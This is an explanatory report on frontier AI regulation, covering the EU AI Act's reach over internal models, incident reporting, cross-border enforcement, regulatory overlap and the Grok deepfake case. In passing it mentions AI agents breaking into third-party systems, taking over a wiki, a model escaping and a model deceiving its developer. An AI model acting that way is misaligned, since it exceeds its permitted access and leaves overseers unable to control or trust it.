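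Suppose a frontier company gives its engineers in Dublin a coding assistant that runs on an unreleased model. The company has made an AI system available for its own use in the EU, which seems to be what the EU AI Act means by putting a system into service. The Act's definition of an AI system doesn't require users to be outside the company, and its list of exemptions doesn't mention internal use as such. Recital 97 would then bring the model behind the assistant under the Act too.

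Pistillo also argues that the company may have placed the assistant on the market, even though nobody has bought it. The Act requires only supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and the supply can be free. The Commission's guide to EU product rules explains commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's deforestation regulation uses a similar phrase that expressly includes use in a trader's own business. This argument is weaker than the one about putting into service, because it relies on definitions from other laws.

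If the engineers worked in San Francisco instead, the company wouldn't be using the assistant in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) might still apply, because it covers providers and deployers outside the EU if a system's output is used in the EU. The assistant's code could end up in a product that Europeans use. But that reading could extend the Act to a lot of software written anywhere in the world, and a court might hesitate to accept it.

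The company's best reply may be that Recital 97 excludes a model its provider uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its coding assistant is convenient but not essential. That was easier to argue when engineers wrote most of the code, and a company whose models write about 90% of its code would struggle to do so.

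The company could also rely on the research exemptions. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as covering work before any deployment, internal or external, so the assistant would lose this exemption once the Dublin engineers began using it in their work. Article 2(6) would still exempt a system that the company had built and used only for scientific research. On his reading, the Act generally covers internal deployment but not the tests before it.

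That conclusion would bring many internal models under the Act, but not the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident, unless OpenAI was already using it for ordinary work in the EU. It would also give companies a reason to describe a model as "in testing" for as long as possible. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may move gradually from experiment to daily use, with no clear moment when deployment begins.

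One practical reason to keep tests exempt is that companies might run fewer of them if every test brought new legal duties. The EU Act itself requires providers to evaluate their most capable models for dangerous abilities, and a useful evaluation may involve turning safeguards off. But this is a better argument against regulating the test than against requiring a report when a test harms somebody outside the company.

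### Proposals to change what companies must report

Arnold and Llerena want the law to require reports of the most worrying events, such as model theft or loss of control, even if nobody has been harmed. They would also include events that reveal advanced abilities in biology or cyberattacks, and failures of a company's safety or security measures. The Hugging Face incident would qualify on several of these grounds, and no one would first have to decide whether a model had been deceptive.

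*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) similarly defines an incident as an event that caused or *could have* caused harm. This definition would include near misses, but it would also produce many more reports, and a small office could have trouble finding the important ones.

To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report the less urgent events periodically, in combined and anonymous form. In an emergency, a developer could send a short notice and write the full report after dealing with the problem. They would also let agencies adjust the categories by regulation, since an event that is surprising today may be routine in two years.

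They warn that a company required to report only what it finds in a risk assessment could avoid the duty by assessing less. The law would therefore also need to set a minimum standard for the assessment.

Huxiu expects that future laws may recognise a "quasi-provider", a company with duties while it trains and evaluates a model it hasn't released. In the EU, this would avoid the argument about whether a model's escape counts as putting it into service. It would probably require amending the Act, because the Act currently defines a provider by market release or putting a system into service.

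On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called on California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it became law, and it was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

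The request is narrower than Arnold and Llerena's proposal because it covers only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face incident fits this description. The takeover of the German wiki probably doesn't, since the agents mainly used the site to post messages. Whether RubyGems would count depends on whose account is correct. A model that deceived its own developer without touching anyone else's systems would fall outside the new rule.

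OpenAI has something to gain from such a change. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that disclose incidents voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A mandatory rule would put OpenAI's competitors in the same position. That doesn't make the proposal a bad one, and legislators have less reason to fear that such a rule would be unworkable if the company with the best-known incident says the law should have covered it.

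The request came ten days before the California legislature's deadline for passing bills in 2026, and no such amendment appears to have followed. A new legislature meets on 7 December. The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53 may not help, because it concerns which models and developers the law covers, not what counts as a critical safety incident.

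## Enforcing rules across borders

The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins, but both companies are based in San Francisco, where European officials can't search offices or seize money.

International lawyers distinguish between a government's power to make rules for a foreign company, to judge whether the company broke them, and to compel it to obey or pay. To make a rule, a government needs only a reasonable connection to the conduct, such as customers who live in its country. Its regulators can then judge the company even if nobody from the company turns up. Compelling the company is much harder because officials can use force only on their own territory unless the other country agrees to help.

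AI laws can apply to companies well outside the jurisdictions that pass them. The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and it can extend to foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it has trained, not by where it is based. An authority's power to compel a company is narrower and depends on what the company has within its reach, such as bank accounts, employees, a representative or sales it doesn't want to lose. New York and Illinois can compel Californian companies more easily than the EU can, because US courts must generally honour the judgments of other states' courts.

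### An EU order to a Californian company

The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach." Suppose a San Francisco company sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, and the AI Office concludes that the company hasn't tested it properly for dangerous abilities. The company can't object that it is American, because its duties come from selling the model in Europe.

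Article 54 of the Act requires the company to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling the model. The representative checks that the company has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the company, which makes it harder for the company to claim that it was never contacted. A representative who thinks the company is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. But the Act's fines for model providers apply only to the provider. The representative could be a small firm that holds none of the company's money, so it would help the AI Office get information but not collect a fine.

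The AI Office would probably start by asking for documents and talking to the company. If that failed, the Commission could ask the company to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. The Act words these measures as requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply.

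The company could challenge a fine in the EU's General Court, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. This can take years. EU courts recently upheld a fine of more than $4 billion on Google after almost eight years of review (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*). Frontier models go out of date much faster. An order to take a model off the market could have an effect sooner, because a challenge doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the court agrees to it.

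If the company lost and still didn't pay, the EU treaties would let the Commission enforce the fine through the courts of any member state where the company had assets. Those courts could seize money in its European bank accounts or payments that European customers owed it.

A European office also makes it easier to know where to send the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million because its software had shut drivers out of their accounts without a proper explanation. The Dutch authority leads on Uber for the whole EU because the company's European head office is in Amsterdam (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*).

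Even when a company has plenty of local assets, payment can be slow. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises several large American technology companies, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, or 0.4%. A court must confirm its fines before companies have to pay them (*Why it may take years for Google to pay*, The Irish Times, 2026). Companies such as Google and Meta have large operations in Ireland, so the low figure probably reflects slow courts more than missing assets. European Commission fines don't need court confirmation, but in competition cases the Commission usually lets companies provide a bank guarantee instead of paying while they appeal.

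The company might also give up its European sales, block European users and keep selling the model elsewhere. The Commission would have kept the model off the EU market, but the company might never do the tests that the AI Office wanted.

### A company with nothing in Europe

Now suppose the company has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. It sells subscriptions through its website and has never appointed a representative. Failing to appoint one breaks the Act, so the Commission can fine the company, and the EU courts can uphold the fine. But the Commission would probably need an American court's help to collect the money.

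The American message board 4chan shows how enforcement across borders might go. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, fined it under Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect users from illegal and harmful content. When Ofcom renewed its demand for £520,000 in 2026, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

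4chan had also sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in 2025. The court dismissed the case, but its opinion discussed whether Ofcom could collect a fine in the United States. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. They also don't necessarily have to enforce penal judgments, which punish the loser instead of compensating a victim. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, quotes the court's discussion.

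The court didn't need these remarks to decide the case, so later courts don't have to follow them. For AI companies, the point about penal judgments could matter more than the constitutional one. 4chan relies on the right to free speech, and a frontier company might struggle to argue that a duty to secure its model violates that right. But a fine under the AI Act is a punishment payable to a public authority, whatever the company did wrong, and an American court could refuse to enforce it for that reason alone.

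In an October 2026 letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety reported 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million (Griffiths, 2026). Only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000, or less than 2% of the amount fined. Griffiths explains that most of Ofcom's early cases involved small foreign services, some of which had deliberately set themselves up to avoid enforcement. If a company has assets in the UK, as the biggest technology companies usually do, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. The 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with Google or OpenAI, though it may be a better one for a small foreign developer that sells a capable model online.

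Regulators can sometimes change a company's conduct without collecting a fine. Of the nine providers that hadn't paid, four had blocked British users and three were carrying on as before, according to an account of Ofcom's evidence to MPs quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) announced fines of £730,000 for a pornography provider that had introduced age checks. The two providers that had paid in full by early October paid far less than that combined, so this provider wasn't one of them.

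But Ofcom can't ask a court to restrict a service just because it hasn't paid a fine. A website that starts complying or blocks British users can leave its old fine unpaid without risking such an order.

Clearview AI, an American company that copies photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them, has faced much larger fines. European regulators found that it had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations use personal data. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million, and Clearview isn't known to have paid any of them. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* describes the case as a test, so far going badly, of Europe's tools for enforcing data protection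 rights.

The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. Holding them responsible might work better than another fine on the company, because a director may want to travel to Europe or own property there.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, and Clearview challenged the fine in court. A tribunal overturned it in 2023, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025 and sent the case back. Monitoring people's behaviour is one of the grounds on which UK data protection law covers a foreign company. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Clearview was still arguing that its technology doesn't do this. More than four years after the fine, the two sides still disagree about whether the law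 applies to Clearview. The company also says that an order to delete its data could end its business, which suggests it has more to fear from such an order than from the fine.

### Reaching a company through its distributors

App stores played an important part in European authorities' 2025 dispute with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company said that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the same week. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it unlawfully sent users' data to China. Neither measure included a fine.

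Apple and Google have offices, money and customers throughout the EU, so they have much more to lose than DeepSeek if they ignore European law. But their app stores control only the app. People can still use a chatbot through its website unless the developer or the user's internet provider blocks it.

DeepSeek cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which wanted clearer warnings that the chatbot can give false answers. The authority closed its investigation in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised to improve its warnings. A company with no European office may still agree to an easy change if it wants to keep its European users.

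To enforce the EU's new ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people, the Commission is also looking at distributors. By the time the ban took effect, it had begun asking Google, Apple and Meta about their platforms' part in distributing such apps (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A frontier company that sells mainly through its own website and direct contracts with businesses would be harder to reach this way.

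### Weights that people have already downloaded

Open-weight models are even harder to control. The Commission could tell a developer to stop publishing a model's weights in the EU, but copies already downloaded would stay in use. Removing DeepSeek's app also doesn't affect companies that run DeepSeek's model on their own servers. Those copies don't have to send data to China, so the Berlin commissioner's complaint wouldn't apply to them.

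The AI Office may have no one in the EU to contact. The Act doesn't require the developer of a free and open-source model to appoint a representative unless the model has systemic risk.

European authorities can still act against organisations that use the model. For example, a software firm in Munich that builds a product on downloaded weights is the provider of an AI system under the Act, and it has an office and a bank account in Germany. However, the authorities could face hundreds of disputes with users instead of one with the developer, and they may not know who most of those users are.

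The US government has taken a similar approach to its own computer systems. An order published on 20 October 2026 requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies have 60 days to request exceptions or more time. The order can work without DeepSeek's cooperation because it binds the agencies, not the developer. But the agencies will have to find out which of their suppliers used DeepSeek's models, and their AI inventories may not show this.

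The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) considers a more hopeful possibility, in which developers of open models gradually adopt more responsible release practices to protect their reputations and market access. The EU could encourage this through trade and the size of its market, though such a shift would help only with future releases.

### Adopting one rule everywhere, or leaving

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules can spread without any foreign government adopting them. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to meet European standards, and selling one product worldwide may be cheaper than making a separate European version. If this happened with AI, the EU could change how frontier companies behave in California without having to collect penalties there. Companies sometimes warn that strict rules will instead make them keep their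 products out of Europe.

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that the AI Act's requirements will spread if following them costs less than preparing separate documents for every country. The EU has 450 million consumers, but Christoph thinks its influence depends on practical details such as the format of a safety report. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use a report written for Brussels if the format were standard; otherwise, the developer might have to prepare five different packages. Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI, since those with their own AI industries may prefer their own rules.

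The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has collected the best evidence on what companies do. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compares each model's release in the EU and the UK with its release in the United States, and uses public sources to work out the most likely reason for any difference.

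| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delays in getting the top-ranked model of the time | One, of 71 days | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The study found 68 delays and non-releases. That total roughly matches the sum of the two overall percentages, so the study seems to count a model twice if a company held it back in both places. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation and nine others mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

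They call these attributions tentative. A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay, even if the product wasn't ready, and public sources often contain little beyond the company's own explanation.

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission couldn't yet impose fines.

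The results give only weak support to the Brussels effect. Companies released 89% of their models in the EU without delay, which would fit either with their building every model to European standards or with European rules hardly affecting most models. The study recorded when models came out, but not whether companies had changed them for customers outside the EU.

The delays count against a strong version of the theory, because they show that companies can treat Europe separately. In September 2024, for example, Meta released versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images, but its licence didn't allow people or companies based in the EU to use them.

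The Brussels effect may depend on the kind of rule. A developer trains a model once for the whole world, so following a European rule on training data could change the product for everyone, and keeping the model out of Europe may be cheaper than complying. A safety report doesn't change the model, and a company that has written one for the AI Office can easily reuse much of it in California. The AI Act's documentation duties may therefore spread more easily than data protection rules.

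Companies have shown that they will hold back individual models from the EU, and Meta has done so often, but there is much less evidence that they would leave the EU altogether. Delays generally became less common over the eight years, possibly because regulators explained how data protection law applied and companies got better at complying. The EU had to wait for a top-ranked model only once, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and European developers could build applications on that model as soon as American developers could.

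Even a short delay disadvantages people who could have used the model. John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, says policymakers should consider this when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The study also suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The US government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos in June because the company, its staff and most of its assets are in the United States.

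### Pressure from the US government

The US government can also penalize the EU for enforcing its rules against American companies. The dispute so far has mostly been about the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest online platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. Some of the companies these laws cover also develop frontier models, so a large AI Act fine would probably cause a similar dispute.

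In 2025 the EU fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million, Google €2.95 billion and the social network X €120 million, according to Fortune (2025). After the fine on X in December, the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened to use "every tool at its disposal", The Jakarta Post (2025) reported. The office mentioned fees or restrictions on foreign services and named European companies that do business in the United States, including Spotify, SAP and the French AI developer Mistral. The European Commission replied that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies" (TechInformed).

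In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the European Commission "really for the first time ever". ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes this remark and sets out what the United States could do if the talks failed. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government investigate foreign trade practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress urged Trump on 21 July to open such an investigation into the EU's digital laws.

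Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million for using its search engine and app store to steer people towards its own services, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Greer called the decision a "real risk" to stable trade. On 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, threatened the EU with a substantial tariff and said the fines would be reversed. An announcement doesn't start the formal process, in which the trade office normally publishes a notice and collects comments before deciding on tariffs. As of 27 July the office hadn't taken those steps, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026).

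The EU avoided escalating the trade dispute. By early August the Commission had extended the suspension of its trade countermeasures against the United States, according to EY's *Trade Talking Points* (2026). But it didn't postpone its new powers over frontier companies, and it later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. National regulators also continued to act. The Dutch regulator fined Uber in August, and the Irish regulator fined Google in September.

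American pressure therefore hasn't stopped European enforcement. It may still have made the Commission more cautious about opening cases or imposing large fines, but outsiders can't easily detect this. The Commission hasn't yet fined a frontier company under the AI Act, so the US government hasn't had to decide how to respond to one.

Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further than tariffs. They would remove foreign regulators' immunity from certain lawsuits, so that Americans targeted by those regulators could sue them in US federal courts. Supporters present the bills as protection against foreign censorship, and it is unclear whether they would cover a fine for poor model security. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

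## One model under many regulators

Even within one country, several authorities usually share responsibility for how people use a frontier model. Most regulators oversee one industry, such as banking or medicine, or one type of harm, such as the misuse of personal data. A fault in a general-purpose model can affect many industries at once, but each regulator has power over only some of the companies involved.

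### One fault, three users

Suppose a frontier company updates its model, and the new version's summaries of long documents sometimes leave out a sentence that contradicts the rest. A bank in the EU uses the model to summarise loan applications. A hospital uses a medical records summariser that another firm built on the same model. The frontier company also offers a public chatbot that summarises news stories.

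| | Bank | Hospital | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the summary leaves out | The applicant has repaid an old debt | The patient is allergic to penicillin | The court acquitted the defendant |
| Who can act against the user | The banking supervisor | The health authority | Nobody, since the user is a member of the public |
| Who can act against the toolmaker | The banking supervisor, if the bank built the tool | The medical device authority, if the tool is a medical device | The authorities in the row below, since the developer made the chatbot |
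| Who can act against the developer | The AI Office | The AI Office | The AI Office, and data protection and consumer authorities |

The banking supervisor can tell the bank to check its summaries or stop using them, but it generally can't order the developer to correct the model. The hospital's tool may count as a medical device if its maker sells it to help with diagnosis or treatment, and the device authority could then require the maker to fix it. The model itself usually isn't a medical device, because its developer sells it for general use.

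More authorities can act against the developer over the chatbot, because the developer offers it directly to the public. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and a summary that leaves out a man's acquittal misrepresents him. Consumer authorities can also act, as Italy's did when it got DeepSeek to improve its warnings about false answers.

The AI Office can investigate the developer in all three cases, but only for breaches of the AI Act. The Act's accuracy requirement applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models. However, a developer must disclose its model's capabilities and limitations to firms that build on it. If the developer knew about the fault and didn't disclose it, the hospital toolmaker could complain to the AI Office. If the developer didn't know, it may not have broken the Act.

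The developer would probably fix this fault anyway, because banks and toolmakers would complain. Commercial pressure is weaker when the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer, such as the defendant in the news story. People may also take longer to notice a fault when the evidence is spread out. The banking supervisor might see a few odd loan decisions and the health authority one dangerous prescription, with no reason to connect them.

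There are still good reasons to divide the work by industry. An omission that hardly matters in a press summary can kill a patient if it occurs in a medical one, and a health authority knows much more about that danger than a general AI regulator would. The main weakness is that no industry regulator is in charge of the developer.

### Supervising the banks' suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest with this problem. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets them directly oversee technology companies that many banks and insurers depend on. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says the authorities started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They also considered how easily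 customers could replace each supplier, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

The 19 designated providers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes the rest as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms. Neither this summary nor the others mention a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

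The UK's list is shorter. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) lists four companies that the Treasury designated from 13 July 2026: the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury can designate a supplier only if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

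More designations may follow. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The four designations in July covered the major cloud providers better than the major AI providers.

Google and Microsoft develop AI models, and banks often buy access to models through a cloud company. If a bank uses Google's Gemini through Google Cloud, its financial regulators can ask Google Cloud about that service. But according to Compare the Cloud, UK oversight covers only what a designated company provides to the financial sector. It wouldn't extend to how Google trains Gemini or what Google's engineers do with an unreleased version.

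DORA and the UK regime also focus on keeping services running. That purpose clearly covers a cloud failure that stops payments, but it is harder to apply to a model that answers every request promptly while leaving out important facts, since nothing has stopped working. DORA's overseers can demand documents, inspect a supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate, but they can only recommend that it change its practices. If the supplier ignores a serious recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

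The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 gives US bank regulators a similar power to examine certain services that outside firms perform for banks. This could help them check how a developer handles a bank's data, but like DORA, the Act gives them no general authority over the developer.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025 people began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. Many of the pictures appeared on X, the social network owned by the same group. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children. Almost none of the authorities that responded had a law written for AI models, so they relied on other existing laws.

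| Authority | Law | Company | Main steps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X | Opened a case on 26 January, still undecided on 3 December |
| Ofcom, UK | Online Safety Act | X | Opened a case on 12 January and narrowed it on 14 October |
| Information Commissioner's Office, UK | Data protection law | X and xAI | Opened an investigation on 3 February |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | Data protection law | X | Announced an inquiry on 17 February |
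| Privacy Commissioner, Canada | Federal privacy law | X and xAI | Found on 11 June that both companies had broken the law |
| Attorney general, California | State laws on public decency and deepfake pornography | xAI | Ordered xAI to stop on 16 January |
| IT ministry, India | Information Technology Act and its 2021 rules | X | Demanded a report on corrective measures in January |

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January, though the block was temporary. Malaysia restricted access the next day and soon announced legal action against X and xAI, according to Hendrix and Jahangir's *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (2026). French police later raided X's Paris offices, European Business Magazine reported in *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes*.

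People could use Grok in three ways. X Corp. provided a version inside the social network, while xAI ran a separate app and website, as well as @Grok, an account on X that answered users in public. The same model produced the pictures in all three, but UK law treated the services differently.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) said that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it does none of these things. Ofcom could investigate how illegal pictures spread on X, but not how xAI's separate Grok service created them. For Grok, the regulator could consider only whether the service needed age checks for pornography.

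In December xAI had added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X that sent users to the separate Grok website to edit them, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Users could then post the result back on X. So although Ofcom regulated X, where users found and posted the pictures, it couldn't investigate illegal images on the Grok website, where they created them.

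Data protection law was more useful against the developer because it applies to anyone who handles personal data, whatever kind of service they run. The UK Information Commissioner's Office is investigating both X and xAI, including how xAI developed Grok and how people used it. The inquiry announced by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) covers only X.

Canada's privacy commissioner published findings within five months, concluding that X and xAI had used people's images without valid consent. The companies replied that users were responsible for what they generated, but the commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and made money from it. The commissioner also found that xAI had rated the occasional creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and had not separately assessed @Grok, where most of the reported harm occurred.

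X told the commissioner that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner replied that nobody knew the original total. The office recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to other recommendations, including a yearly outside audit.

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, can't fine companies or force them to change their policies, according to The American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI’s Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026). IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reported that he called for stronger powers when he announced the Grok findings.

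The Commission and Ofcom have much stronger powers but have moved more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding by 14 October, when it dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography. It did so because X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography, but Ofcom said the fault wasn't directly related to the Grok reports.

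The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires X to publish yearly reports on such risks. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it, and that platforms shouldn't be able to choose to leave out a service.

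The case could take a long time. The Commission took two years to fine X €120 million in an earlier case under the same law. Another case, against Meta, began in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in the second half of 2028.

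The companies changed Grok much sooner than that. On 8 January xAI stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised pictures of real people, and six days later it extended the block to the other two services. By then Ofcom had demanded an explanation, two countries had restricted access and newspapers around the world had covered the story. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most, but no regulator had yet reached a finding or imposed a fine. Canada's commissioner still criticised the companies for taking more than ten days to act.

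### Brussels and the national authorities

Since 2 December 2026 the EU AI Act has also banned AI systems that make such images. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban more than firm enforcement of existing laws. The ban does have one advantage over the Digital Services Act, which is that authorities can use it against the maker of an AI system that isn't part of a large platform.

Different authorities enforce the AI Act for different products. The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, including high-risk ones and those that break the Act's bans. If one company makes both the model and the system, as xAI does with Grok, the AI Office can supervise the system too. The national financial supervisor normally oversees high-risk systems that banks use, so a bank can deal with an authority it already knows.

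Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and name one of them as a single contact point. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one. The number has probably grown since, and some countries may have chosen their authorities without completing the notification. But where a country has no working authority, a toolmaker can ignore the Act at little risk, and a patient with a complaint may not know where to send it.

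The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so these countries have until December 2027 to prepare for the bank case and, if the hospital's tool is a medical device, until August 2028 for the hospital case. The delay doesn't cover the bans, which already apply.

If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the Act lets it ask the AI Office to get that information from the developer. The AI Office must then pass on what it has within 30 days. In the hospital example, the national authority could learn this way that the fault came from the model and not from the toolmaker's software, but it would still need the AI Office to act against the developer.

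### Washington and the states

In the United States, the main dispute is about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute, but it hasn't. The Trump administration has tried to limit these laws in other ways.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to federal broadband programme money not meant for building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order and the steps that followed.

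On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By June the White House was discussing a deal with Congress that would override some state AI laws in return for support on child safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). A group of states subpoenaed OpenAI on the day that report came out, using the kind of investigative power that such a deal might restrict.

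On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The agency argued that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act wherever the two conflict. Under this doctrine, called implied preemption, federal law can override state law even if Congress never expressly said so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its act before the agency made the proposal.

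The main court challenge also targeted Colorado's law. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but in May the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, but they can't fully explain it, since Colorado had begun postponing the law before the federal government got involved.

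Other states kept legislating. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that states were passing narrower laws than before, such as laws on children's use of chatbots and the prevention of AI-caused catastrophes. Illinois passed its frontier law the following month. According to Broadband Breakfast, none of the main federal efforts to override state laws had become a statute by the end of November 2026. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois therefore remain in place, but companies deciding how much to spend on compliance have to consider that Congress might override them.

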